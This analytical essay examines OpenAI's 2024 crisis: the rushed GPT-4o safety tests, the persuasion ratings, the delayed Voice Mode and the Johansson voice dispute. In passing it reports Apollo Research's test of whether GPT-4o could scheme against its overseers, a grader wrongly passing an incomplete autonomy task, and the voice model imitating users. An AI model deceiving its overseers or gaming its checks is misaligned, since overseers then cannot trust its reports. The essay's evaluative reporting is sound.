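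One test of the two explanations is whether Leike would have been satisfied under a different chief executive. Murati was the obvious alternative, since the board made her interim chief executive when it fired Altman. Yet she was among those who refused the team's requests, and she reportedly told Leike that the promise had never been realistic. He would probably have had much the same trouble getting chips under her. He might have trusted her more for being frank about the promise, but in his thread he complained about priorities and did not accuse anyone of lying.

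Distrust was the larger part of Sutskever's reasons, and it had less to do with resources. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before November 2023. If his memory is right, his doubts began before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so neither the board crisis nor the rush of products that followed ChatGPT's success can have destroyed his trust. The New Yorker found similar complaints in notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the two men's documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

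Some of Sutskever's complaints were about his own position. He accused Altman of turning Pachocki against him, and said in the deposition that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Pachocki later replaced him as chief scientist. A dispute like this could lead a chief scientist to resign even from a company with no commercial products.

But at least one complaint did involve a product, GPT-4 Turbo, and its safety review. In the 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about the "DSB", the deployment safety board that reviewed models before release. He had heard this from Murati and never checked it with Kwon. In the deposition, he admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had opposed one. The episode is therefore poor evidence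 of what Altman did, but it suggests that in autumn 2023 Sutskever believed Altman couldn't be trusted on the safety review of a new model. Sutskever had come to that view, and tried to have Altman fired, before GPT-4o existed as a product.

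## What insiders told reporters about the GPT-4o safety tests

Leike complained that safety "processes" had fallen behind products but gave no example. Over the next five months, people inside OpenAI told reporters about a possible example, the safety tests of GPT-4o.

The Washington Post published the first account, in the story that the Sun Journal carried, and the Washington Examiner summarised it on 12 July in *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024). The Wall Street Journal published the second on 27 September, in the article that also described the attempt to bring Sutskever back. Slashdot summarised that article under its original headline, *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*, and thezvi quoted its main passages on GPT-4o in *AI #84*. Fortune published the third on 1 October. In *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*, Kahn, Goldman and Hays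 (2024) wrote that they had confirmed parts of the Journal's timeline with multiple sources of their own.

Most of the insiders spoke anonymously. The Post's sources feared retaliation, and Fortune's feared breaking the confidentiality terms in their employment or exit agreements.

### From the April warning to the launch

GPT-4o was the first big test of the Preparedness Framework, which was less than five months old. The preparedness team knew weeks ahead that it would be short of time. A representative of the team told the Post that he had raised the problem in April with OpenAI's leaders, including Murati. They agreed that if tests of the finished model showed anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

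The plan had a sensible basis. Developers save versions of a model as they train it, so a fairly recent version has had most of the same training as the finished model. If that version tested well below the danger threshold, the finished model is unlikely to be far above it. The main worry is that an ability could change late in training. The last stages focus largely on how a model talks to people, which could affect its persuasiveness more than its knowledge of biology.

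Under the plan, a bad test result would have changed which version of GPT-4o the public got, but OpenAI could still have gone ahead with its launch on 13 May.

A few weeks before that date, the team began "dry runs" so that testing could start as soon as the finished model arrived. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results. This new board of advisers received the scorecard of risks and told OpenAI's leaders if anything needed to change. The board was the main check on the testers' work, so hurrying it removed some protection even if the tests were sound.

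Before testing of the model began, OpenAI invited employees to a party at one of its San Francisco offices to celebrate the launch. One of the Post's sources complained that the leaders had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe" and said, "We basically failed at the process."

The party invitations are fairly weak evidence that managers would have ignored a bad result. With the fallback plan in place, OpenAI could expect to launch some version of GPT-4o whatever the tests found, and the staff themselves expected the model to pass. The invitations do suggest that managers regarded the result as a formality, which is what dismayed many employees.

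The team had little more than a week with the finished model. One of Fortune's sources said that people worked 20 hours or more a day and that the safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes sided with them before and delayed a launch over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she told them the date could not change. Her refusal is compatible with the April agreement, since a fallback plan protects against a bad result without moving the date.

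Kahn and colleagues reported that by launch day the safety teams had not entirely finished or verified their testing. OpenAI went ahead based on the teams' preliminary assessment that GPT-4o was safe to launch. The Journal similarly reported, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that the staff had no time to double-check their work and based their first results on incomplete data.

OpenAI had begun testing GPT-4o for dangers before that week, although the headlines could suggest otherwise. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, describes evaluations throughout training and then "a final sweep before model launch". The compressed week before the release was apparently this final sweep.

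### Why the date could not move

Fortune's sources said OpenAI knew that Google would introduce many AI features at its I/O conference on 14 May and preview a model with abilities similar to GPT-4o's. They said OpenAI chose 13 May for its launch to draw attention away from those announcements and stop people from concluding that Google was pulling ahead. The Journal reported the same motive.

OpenAI denied this. It told Fortune that nothing except its own internal safety and readiness processes determined when it released a model.

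The denial is hard to reconcile with what the preparedness team's representative told the Post. If the testers' readiness had set the date of the presentation, he would have had no reason to warn Murati in April that time would be tight, and nobody would have needed a second version in reserve. Something else set the date, and Google's conference is by far the most likely candidate. The denial may still be true in a narrower sense, if OpenAI means that it would not have released a model that had failed its tests.

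Companies often time launches to upset a rival, which is not unsafe if testers still have the time they need. According to the Journal, Murati repeatedly delayed OpenAI's planned launches of a search product and of voice interaction because she thought they weren't ready. But GPT-4o's launch date depended on another company's calendar, so a delay of even two days would have defeated the purpose of the timing.

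### Where the accounts differ

The three reports agree on the main events, but the number of people behind each claim varies a lot.

| Claim | Reported by | Sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety staff felt pressure to hurry the tests | The Post | Three people |
| "We basically failed at the process" | The Post | One of those three |
| The fallback plan, the dry runs and the executives' support | The Post | The preparedness team's representative |
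| The tests took a single week and were sufficient | The Post | The preparedness team's representative |
| Testers had nine days | The Journal and Fortune | One person at Fortune; number unclear at the Journal |
| Murati refused to allow more time | Fortune | One person |
| Google's conference decided the date | The Journal and Fortune | More than one person at Fortune; number unclear at the Journal |
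| A later test put persuasion above OpenAI's limit | The Journal and Fortune | "People familiar with the project" at the Journal; one person at Fortune |

The difference between a week and nine days matters little. If the nine days ended on the eve of the launch, they ran from Saturday 4 May to Sunday 12 May, and the representative could easily have called one working week and the weekends on either side a week. He may also have been counting only the preparedness tests, while Fortune's source was talking about safety assessments in general.

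*OpenAI Facing Internal Conflicts Amid Sam Altman's Push for Moneymaking Products*, a summary of the Journal's article, repeats the figures of nine days and 20 hours a day. That would come to 180 hours per person, or about four and a half ordinary working weeks. Nobody can keep that up for nine days, so the 20-hour figure probably describes the worst days. The testers may still have worked a respectable number of hours, but long hours are a poor substitute for time to recheck a surprising result or have a rested colleague look at it.

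The representative and the source who said "We basically failed at the process" were judging different things, so they weren't contradicting each other. When the representative said that a week was enough to complete the tests, he meant that his team had got through its list. The other source was complaining that OpenAI had planned the launch before it had the results, which would be a failure of process even if the team had run every test perfectly.

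The accounts seem to disagree about whether the work was finished. The representative said that the tests were complete, while the Journal and Fortune described incomplete data and unverified results. Perhaps the team had run all the tests but not finished analysing the results. If the accounts do conflict, the representative had more reason to slant his, because he was probably speaking with OpenAI's approval. The Post described him as a representative of the team and quoted him alongside the company's spokesperson.

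That makes his admissions more convincing, and he had no obvious motive to invent them. He said the timing had been "squeezed", that this was "just not the best way to do it" and that the team was rethinking its whole approach. He said the staff told each other afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests to meet the safety commitments it made to the White House in 2023, and had held back some of the model's multimedia features to continue its safety work. In October, *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (Axios, 2024) quoted the company as saying it had "followed a deliberate and empirical safety process". OpenAI did not dispute in either statement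 that the final tests took about a week.

It is also unclear how many people thought the model itself was dangerous. According to Axios, the Journal reported concerns that GPT-4o was "too risky to deploy safely". But the employees in the Sun Journal story expected the model to pass the safety tests and objected to how OpenAI had treated the testing procedure. Their version is easier to believe, because GPT-4o was not much more capable with text than a model OpenAI already sold.

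### The persuasion finding

The most serious claim came from Fortune's source, who said a safety researcher discovered through a test after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's limit for persuasion. The researcher told others at the company that the model might deserve a "high" rating. Before the launch, according to OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group had recommended rating it "borderline medium" for persuasion, just above low.

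People familiar with the project gave the Journal a similar account. The Journal, as quoted by thezvi, defined persuasion as the ability to create content that can change people's beliefs and get them to do potentially dangerous or illegal things.

A "high" rating would have barred the release under OpenAI's rules. If the company had confirmed one after the launch, it would have had to add safeguards that lowered the rating or withdraw a model it was offering to everyone for free.

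OpenAI told Fortune that the higher ratings resulted from a methodological flaw in the later tests and did not reflect the model's actual risk. The company therefore accepts that GPT-4o's persuasiveness was tested again after the launch and that the results were worse, but it disputes the quality of those tests. Kahn and colleagues give no details of the flaw, so an outsider can't tell who was right.

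OpenAI's explanation is plausible. A model that had only just reached medium would have to be far more persuasive than the first tests suggested to deserve a "high". OpenAI later rated o1, a more capable model, only medium for persuasion because it did not outperform top human writers. A flawed test could also easily exaggerate a model's persuasiveness. For example, if testers compare how far people change their minds after reading arguments by the model and by human writers, choosing weak writers will make the model look better than it is.

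But a mistake could just as easily have made the first result too low, and the testers had no time to check their work. OpenAI also had more reason to look for errors in the later test, because it threatened a product already on the market.

The company added that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely since May. This is reassuring about some dangers but not much about persuasion. People usually don't know when a chatbot has talked them into a false belief, so the harm could be widespread without anyone reporting it.

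Thezvi thought that GPT-4o was safe enough to release, and that OpenAI could reasonably have given it less than full safety testing because it did little to advance what AI could do. He still found the episode "rather damning". He argued that managers had overridden the safety process just to announce something before Google did, so there was little reason to expect them to follow it when the danger was real. On his argument, it hardly matters whether the later persuasion test was flawed, because OpenAI launched the model before its staff had time to find out.

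In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that the framework covers (Fortune, 2025). After that, a finding like the researcher's would not have blocked a release. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. An outside safety researcher, who asked to remain anonymous, told Fortune that OpenAI could reasonably deal with malicious persuasion through its terms of service, and that the risk was hard to evaluate before a release. If he is right about the difficulty of evaluation, neither the "medium" rating of May 2024 nor the later "high" rating deserves much confidence.

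### How strong the evidence is

The reports of a compressed schedule are very likely true. Three news organisations published them within three months, and a representative of the preparedness team conceded the main point. That concession is stronger evidence than the number of reports, because the same few people may have talked to several reporters. The Journal and Fortune published within five days of each other, just after Murati announced that she was leaving, and both described nine days of testing and 20-hour workdays.

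The details that look worst for OpenAI have less support. Fortune seems to have relied on one person for the nine-day schedule, the plea to Murati and the persuasion finding. The Journal's reporting supports the schedule and the persuasion finding, but only Fortune reported that Murati refused the plea. A spokesperson for Murati denied that the rush to release models played any part in her decision to leave, but that denial doesn't address the reported refusal.

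Reporters also had no access to the test results. Andrew Strait, a former ethics and policy researcher at Google DeepMind, told the Post that outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies were following their internal policies. Without the anonymous sources, the public would have known only that OpenAI had rated the model medium risk and released it.

### What the tests have to do with the resignations

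None of the three reports attributes either resignation to the launch. The Post mentioned Leike's exit and quoted his line about "shiny products" in the middle of its account of the tests. That placement encourages readers to connect his exit to the tests, but the Post quoted nobody who did so. Sutskever had been away since November, so he is very unlikely to have had any part in the tests.

People who knew about the testing told a national newspaper about the party and the failed process. If Leike had resigned in protest at either, some of them would probably have known, and it would have been the most newsworthy thing they had to tell. Nobody is on record as saying he did. This is only slight evidence that neither triggered his resignation, since the reporters may not have asked and Leike may not have told the testers why he was leaving.

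Murati's refusal to delay GPT-4o is the best evidence in the reports that the launch triggered Leike's resignation. If she had previously been willing to delay launches for the safety teams, their position had got worse in the weeks before Leike reached what he called his "breaking point". He could have heard about the refusal quickly, because the framework required the preparedness staff to consult his team. But it would have triggered his resignation only if he cared more about it than about the chips that managers had been denying his team for months, and there is no evidence that he did.

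The reports better fit the view that the problems with the GPT-4o tests were a symptom of a wider problem at OpenAI. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned from the company in February 2024, said in a podcast interview that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. He left three months before the GPT-4o launch, so he was presumably describing work on earlier products.

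The pressure apparently continued, although Held had promised the Post that OpenAI would allow more time for testing in future. In April 2025, eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside said they had been getting "just days" to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). The six months isn't strictly comparable with the week for GPT-4o, which covered only the final version, but testing time had clearly fallen.

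The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* suggested that the rush happened either because OpenAI was reckless or because its managers thought people were exaggerating the dangers of current AI. The second explanation fits the details better, since managers who didn't care at all would hardly have paid for evaluators in several cities or agreed to keep an earlier version in reserve. If they were confident that the model was harmless, they might well have done both and still refused to move the date. Leike could fairly have called that a disagreement about priorities, and it would have existed even without GPT-4o.

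The representative told the Post that the preparedness team had the full support of top executives. He may have been exaggerating, but the money spent on evaluators is some evidence of that support. By contrast, managers were keeping Leike's own team short of chips.

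## What OpenAI's own documents show about the tests and the delayed voice feature

OpenAI's written rules set no minimum testing time, so running GPT-4o's final tests in about a week did not break them. The company's documents also show that outside testing of the model continued for more than a month after the launch. Much of that later testing was probably of the new Voice Mode, which OpenAI had demonstrated in May but did not release to anyone until the end of July.

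### The rules in force in May 2024

The Preparedness Framework defined its four ratings separately for each of the four risks it covered. For cyberattacks, a "low" model helps attackers only with side tasks such as translation. A "medium" model makes skilled attackers much more productive, for example by more than doubling their speed at key tasks. A "high" model can find and exploit valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help, and a "critical" model can do so across all software. OpenAI called its estimates of these thresholds "speculative".

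Testers had to look for the worst a model could do, using carefully designed prompts and versions of the model specially trained for misuse. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower after safeguards. It could continue developing a model that rated high, but not one that rated critical.

The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, then the chief executive, or someone he chose, made the decision, which the board could reverse. The chief executive or his delegate also appointed the group's members, after consulting the board. The group could warn against a launch but could not stop one. OpenAI said its leaders could decide without the group, which had no power to "filibuster".

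One of the framework's two worked examples describes a newly trained model rated high for persuasion. In the example, the group's chair accepts the testers' evidence, the company's leaders agree, and the model stays unreleased until safeguards bring the rating down. Either the chair or the leaders could have rejected the evidence. So when OpenAI dismissed the later test that reportedly put GPT-4o above the persuasion limit, it made a decision that the framework left to the company's managers.

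The framework required staff to test a model as often as needed to catch any significant change in its abilities, including before, during and after training, and whenever the effective computing power behind it more than doubled. It set fixed intervals only for other things, such as a monthly report and a safety drill at least once a year. OpenAI wrote that the drills should include ways to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture", so it had foreseen that commercial pressure could distort a safety decision, but it hadn't guaranteed its testers a set number of days.

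### Who tested GPT-4o, and when

OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card on 8 August 2024, almost three months after the launch. More than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries had tried to make the model misbehave, in 45 languages between them. They worked in four phases from early March to late June:

| Phase | Testers | What they tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | Early versions, still in development |
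| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions, with improved safeguards |
| 4 | 65 | Near-final versions, through the voice feature in the iPhone app |

The launch on 13 May came about ten weeks into this work, when about six weeks remained. OpenAI didn't date the individual phases, but the fourth covered spoken conversation, so it probably accounts for most of the testing after the launch. That would make the late finish less worrying, because the public didn't yet have the voice feature.

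It doesn't settle the matter, though. On 8 August, OpenAI was still red teaming GPT-4o's API, which other companies use to build the model into their products. Developers had been using the API for text since May. OpenAI didn't say whether the unfinished work concerned text or the speech features developers were still waiting for.

OpenAI (2024) gave a smaller number of testers, "more than 70" outside experts, in the safety update it published on 21 May for an international AI summit in Seoul. The most likely reason for the difference is that red teaming still had about five weeks to run. The phase sizes fit this explanation. They add up to 170 places for a little over 100 people, so many testers must have taken part more than once. The 105 places in the first three phases could easily have gone to about 70 people, and the last phase would then have brought in about 30 new ones.

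The update came eight days after the launch and four days after Leike's thread. In it, OpenAI promised to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches". The company made this promise about seven weeks before the Washington Post published its story about the squeezed tests, so it wasn't responding to that story.

OpenAI presented the extra testing time as necessary for its next, more capable model, and did not admit that GPT-4o's testers had had too little. Still, it would have had less reason to promise more time if it had been satisfied with GPT-4o's schedule. OpenAI may also have been responding to Leike, who had just accused it of neglecting safety processes, so the promise does not independently confirm what he wrote.

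### The four ratings

GPT-4o's results were far from alarming in three of the four categories. OpenAI gave the model 172 tasks from hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each. It completed 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It often began with a reasonable strategy but didn't try another when the first one failed.

For biological weapons, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer relevant questions using the internet, GPT-4o or a version of GPT-4o that would not refuse dangerous requests. In a separate automated test of practical laboratory knowledge, the model scored 69% when testers took its most common answer from ten tries. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o fell short of the company's medium threshold. The framework's category also included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the card describes tests only for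 biological ones.

The autonomy tests included setting up another AI model on a rented server. GPT-4o completed some steps of such tasks but never a whole one in 100 trials. In a few runs, the automated grader wrongly passed it. In one of these, GPT-4o started the web server as instructed but did not connect it to a real AI model, which the task also required.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o "low" for autonomy, but could reasonably have rated it medium. Under the framework, a model could reach medium just by completing well-specified coding tasks on a small, artificial project, with basic supporting software. GPT-4o passed 95% of OpenAI's research coding interview, although the company counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. It also completed 19% of 477 software engineering tasks on the first attempt. A medium rating would also have allowed OpenAI to release the model.

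Two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research, also assessed the model. METR gave it 86 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and similar work, and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Apollo tested whether it could scheme, meaning trick its overseers to pursue a goal, and judged it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. Their findings support OpenAI's view that the model was fairly harmless. But both assessments came after the release of the text version, so OpenAI can't have relied on them in deciding to release it.

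### How OpenAI measured persuasion

Persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o rated above low. For text, OpenAI measured how much the model's articles and chatbots changed participants' opinions on selected political topics, and compared them with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. The text version "marginally" reached medium under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance.

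The three comparisons are hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't say how many people took part in this test or what counted as doing better. If any higher average counted, a model exactly as persuasive as the writers would have done better in about six of the twelve comparisons, so three would suggest that GPT-4o was slightly less persuasive. But OpenAI may have counted only differences too large to attribute to chance. With the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce fewer than one such result in twelve comparisons on average, and three would mean that the model was more persuasive on some topics.

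The voice test was larger and easier to interpret. It involved more than 3,800 people in US states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe, presumably so that the experiment couldn't affect a close election. Some participants listened to a recorded message from GPT-4o or a person, and others had a spoken conversation with one or the other. OpenAI then measured changes in their hypothetical party preferences.

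GPT-4o's recordings shifted participants' opinions 78% as much as human recordings did, and its conversations shifted them 65% as much as conversations with people. When OpenAI surveyed the participants again a week later, it reported effects near zero, at 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI recordings. It rated the voice version's persuasion risk as low.

The two ratings don't show that GPT-4o was more persuasive in writing than in speech, because OpenAI tested the two differently. It compared the text chatbots with articles and the voice model with a live human conversation, which is probably a harder standard. It also changed what it measured, from opinions on particular topics to support for a party.

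Neither experiment suggests a model close to the "high" rating, but both were tests of political opinion. The framework also classed deception and social engineering as persuasion, including talking someone into revealing a password. Its sample scorecard, meant only as an illustration, included tests of whether a model could write a convincing phishing email or get people to donate money. OpenAI reported no such results for GPT-4o, so the published figures don't rule out a higher rating on a different kind of test.

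The Safety Advisory Group's "borderline medium" rating was for GPT-4o without safeguards, so if the tests were right, the model could meet the release rule without any. OpenAI didn't mention any later test with a worse result in the card. Reporters learned of one that autumn, but it isn't publicly known whether it took place before or after 8 August.

### How OpenAI later dropped persuasion

OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025 and limited it to risks that were plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" meant much the same as "catastrophic" had in the first version, except that the threshold for deaths and grave injuries was now in the thousands. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that persuasion does not fit these criteria, but does not specify which ones it fails.

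The company said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating covert influence operations. It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. That is reasonable, because one company's release decisions can't do much about propaganda written with someone else's model. But one could say the same of cyberattacks, which the company kept in the framework.

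The new version also listed risks that needed more research before OpenAI could set firm rules for them. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion wasn't even on that list. He had thought covering persuasion was one of the best features of the original framework, partly because other companies' frameworks didn't. The list would have been a natural place for a risk that OpenAI still considered serious but didn't know how to measure.

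OpenAI also removed the "low" and "medium" ratings because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work, meaning that staff did nothing different when a model moved from one to the other. GPT-4o's most closely examined result, the text version's narrow move into medium, therefore had no practical effect on its release, which only a "high" rating would have affected.

The new rules also relied more on automated tests, with occasional deeper studies to check them. OpenAI said it was releasing models more often and needed methods that could keep up. Faster tests would help a team with only a week, but experiments with thousands of human participants, like the one on GPT-4o's voice, are hard to speed up this way.

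OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it included "harmful manipulation" in a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), written to explain how its practices matched new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remained its main set of rules. That August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced another revision of those rules but didn't mention persuasion.

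### What the documents leave out

The system card is good evidence of which tests OpenAI ran and what ratings it gave, but much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI rushed the tests during the disputed week in May. OpenAI gave dates for the red teaming but not for the hacking, biology, persuasion or autonomy tests, so a reader can't tell which results its leaders had when they approved the launch. It also didn't report how many hours the testers worked, whether anyone rechecked their results or whether they asked for more time.

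OpenAI also wrote the card with hindsight. By August, the Post had reported the complaints about the tests, and GPT-4o had been public for twelve weeks without an obvious disaster. The company had a strong incentive to emphasise how much testing it had done, and it didn't have to describe arguments over the schedule.

OpenAI published two different scores for what appears to be the same test of GPT-4o. It converted its existing safety questions into speech to check whether the model would give unsafe answers aloud. The PDF of the card gives a score of 0.93 for avoiding unsafe spoken answers, while the web version gives 1.0. Neither score is alarming, and OpenAI may have updated one version. But outsiders couldn't work out which was right because they had no access to the underlying data.

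The card's credits list Leike and Sutskever under "Additional Leadership", alongside Altman, Murati, Brockman and more than a dozen others. Neither appears among the people credited with the preparedness, safety and policy work. Sutskever had been away from the office since November, so his listing probably reflects his rank. The credits are consistent with neither man having had a direct role in testing GPT-4o, but they don't show what Leike heard about it from colleagues.

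### The long wait for the voice feature

The public got GPT-4o in stages, and only the first came in launch week:

| Date (2024) | Stage |
| --- | --- |
| 13 May | OpenAI releases the text and image features and demonstrates the new Voice Mode |
| 25 June | OpenAI postpones the first, limited release of Voice Mode by a month |
| 30 July | A small group of paying subscribers gets Voice Mode |
| 24 September | OpenAI begins giving it to all Plus and Team subscribers |

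In May, OpenAI said the voice feature would arrive "in the coming weeks". TechRadar's *ChatGPT fans are furious as OpenAI delays rollout of next-gen Voice Mode* contrasted the new schedule with that promise. The first subscribers waited eleven weeks, and most others waited at least nineteen.

OpenAI said in June that it needed "one more month to reach our bar to launch". *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT Voice Mode Release* (iPhone in Canada, 2024) quotes three examples of the remaining work: improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content, improving the user experience, and preparing the company's computers to serve millions of people without slowing the conversation. VentureBeat presented the first as the reason for the delay, but the other two would have delayed any product. OpenAI also planned to give all Plus subscribers access in the autumn, and Digital Trends quoted its warning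 that the timing depended on "meeting our high safety and reliability bar".

The safety reason was probably genuine, because testers had found real problems. In rare cases, the model had imitated the voice of the person talking to it. In one recording OpenAI published, it suddenly shouts "No!" and continues in a voice like the tester's. Fraudsters could use a model that copies voices, so OpenAI restricted it to a few preset voices, having already withdrawn one of the originals, Sky, in May. OpenAI also added a program that monitored the output and ended the conversation if the voice changed. In OpenAI's own tests, this program caught every meaningful change.

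An early version of the model refused to identify a stranger from a recording of their voice 83% of the time, and the released version refused 98% of the time. OpenAI also raised the proportion of correct responses to questions about a speaker's personal characteristics from 60% to 84%. The model was supposed to refuse to guess someone's intelligence, for example, but could give a cautious answer about their accent. To avoid copyright trouble, OpenAI told the model not to sing during the limited release.

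OpenAI didn't say how much of this improvement came after the May demonstration, but the dates suggest that the delay of about a month was useful. The company had originally planned to begin the limited release in late June, just as the outside testers were finishing, which would have left almost no time to fix anything they found in the last phase.

The delay also shows that OpenAI presented Voice Mode before it was ready. The company acknowledged on 13 May that it still had work to do. It could have waited until July to show the feature and released it the same week, but it reportedly did not want Google to hold its developer conference without competition.

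OpenAI therefore let safety work affect when customers got the voice feature, but apparently not when it demonstrated the feature publicly. A delayed release annoys subscribers and postpones some income, but delaying the demonstration would have lost the publicity for good. The delayed release is some evidence against the claim that OpenAI would release anything to win a race, though OpenAI also needed the time to make the product work, which weakens that evidence.

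OpenAI also released the text version of GPT-4o on launch day and delayed the voice version, although it had rated text a medium risk for persuasion and voice a low one. This makes sense if managers were mainly worried about fraud, privacy, copyright and offensive speech, which are ordinary risks of a consumer product and not the catastrophic risks the framework was about. The extra care over Voice Mode therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would take as much care over the dangers that concerned Leike.

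Leike and Sutskever resigned almost six weeks before OpenAI announced the postponement, so neither was reacting to it. When they resigned, OpenAI had already said it was holding Voice Mode back, so any protest against the release itself could only have been about the text and image features.

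## The dispute with Scarlett Johansson over the Sky voice

On 19 May 2024, two days after Leike published his complaints, OpenAI withdrew Sky, the ChatGPT voice used in the GPT-4o demonstration, after the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like her. Johansson had played an AI system that a lonely man falls in love with in the 2013 film *Her*, and Altman had twice asked her to voice ChatGPT. The dispute had almost nothing to do with why either man left, though reporters soon treated it and the resignations as parts of one crisis.

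### From the casting call to the withdrawal

OpenAI started looking for voices a year before the GPT-4o launch. It hired casting directors in early 2023 and agreed with them on criteria for the voices, including "an approachable voice that inspires trust". On 10 May they put out a call for actors and received more than 400 submissions in under a week, according to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024). The casting team narrowed these to 14 and presented its favourites to OpenAI, which chose five. The actors recorded in San Francisco in June and July.

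Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, said she "kept a tight tent" around the project and made Murati the only decision-maker. She told The Washington Post that Altman was on a world tour for much of the casting (*OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, 2024).

Altman spoke to Johansson on 11 September 2023, after the recording sessions, about her becoming a sixth voice. She turned him down a week later through her agent. On 25 September OpenAI released the five voices it already had, including Sky. The Washington Post wrote at the time that Sky "sounds somewhat similar to Scarlett Johansson", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's later article *OpenAI asked to use Scarlett Johansson’s voice*.

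On Friday 10 May 2024, Altman contacted Johansson's team again, told them about the coming launch and asked whether she might reconsider. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on Monday 13 May, before she had replied, and used Sky in the demonstration. The new model made the voice much livelier. Grantham-Philips (2024) reported in *Scarlett Johansson says she’s ‘shocked, angered and in disbelief’* that in one of OpenAI's videos the voice responds to a compliment with "oh stop it, you're making me blush". Altman posted the single word "her" on X on the day of the presentation.

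OpenAI says its talks with Johansson's team about Sky began on 15 May. Her lawyers sent two letters asking how the company had made the voice. OpenAI announced just before midnight Pacific time on Sunday 19 May that it was pausing Sky, and Johansson published her account the next day, according to NPR's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024).

### Two accounts of the same events

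| Point | Johansson's account | OpenAI's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Altman offered to hire her as ChatGPT's voice, and she declined | Altman discussed making her a sixth voice alongside the other five, and she declined |
| May 2024 | Altman asked her to reconsider two days before the demonstration | Altman asked her three days before it to reconsider becoming an additional voice in future |
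| Whose voice Sky was | One so like hers that her closest friends could not tell the difference | The natural voice of another professional actress |
| Whether the likeness was deliberate | Altman's "her" post insinuated that it was | OpenAI never intended Sky to resemble her |
| Why OpenAI withdrew Sky | It "reluctantly" agreed after her lawyers wrote | It paused the voice out of respect for her |

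Both sides agree that Altman approached Johansson twice and that she refused the first time. Fortune (2024) reported that she said she had no time to answer the second approach. The main dispute is whether OpenAI meant Sky to sound like her.

The accounts disagree on whether Altman approached Johansson two or three days before the launch, but this matters less than what he was asking for. OpenAI said it wanted her for later, which is probably true, because it could hardly have signed her on the Friday, recorded her and had a new voice working by Monday.

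Johansson said that friends, family and the public noticed the likeness nine months after she refused (Gerut, 2024, *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel*). OpenAI had finished recording the actress behind Sky before Altman made Johansson his first offer, but many people concluded that the company had copied her voice after failing to get it. Some retellings still repeat that mistake. TechRadar's *'When I heard the released demo, I was shocked'*, from August 2026, describes Altman as going ahead with a near-indistinguishable voice after she declined.

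### The casting records and the voice tests

The Washington Post published a review of the casting on 22 May, based on documents, recordings, and interviews with people involved in the casting and the agent of the actress behind Sky. The casting flier asked for non-union actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging [and] charismatic" voices, but it did not ask for a voice like Johansson's. OpenAI hired the actress in June 2023. Her agent said the actress had confirmed that OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or *Her*. The reporters listened to short recordings of her original voice test and thought her natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

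This is strong evidence against the suggestion, made by some people online, that OpenAI built Sky from recordings of Johansson. It is weaker evidence about what OpenAI's managers wanted when they chose among the finalists. OpenAI supplied the documents, and it pays the agent's client for as long as it uses her voice. The actress also may not know why OpenAI chose her.

Two technical comparisons supported the view that Sky's voice belonged to someone other than Johansson. Rijul Gupta, chief executive of DeepMedia, which detects faked recordings, used the company's software to check whether Sky's voice matched Johansson's. He found no evidence of a match and thought it "very unlikely" that OpenAI had cloned her voice, but he added that no system is perfect and that only OpenAI knew for certain, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match* (2024).

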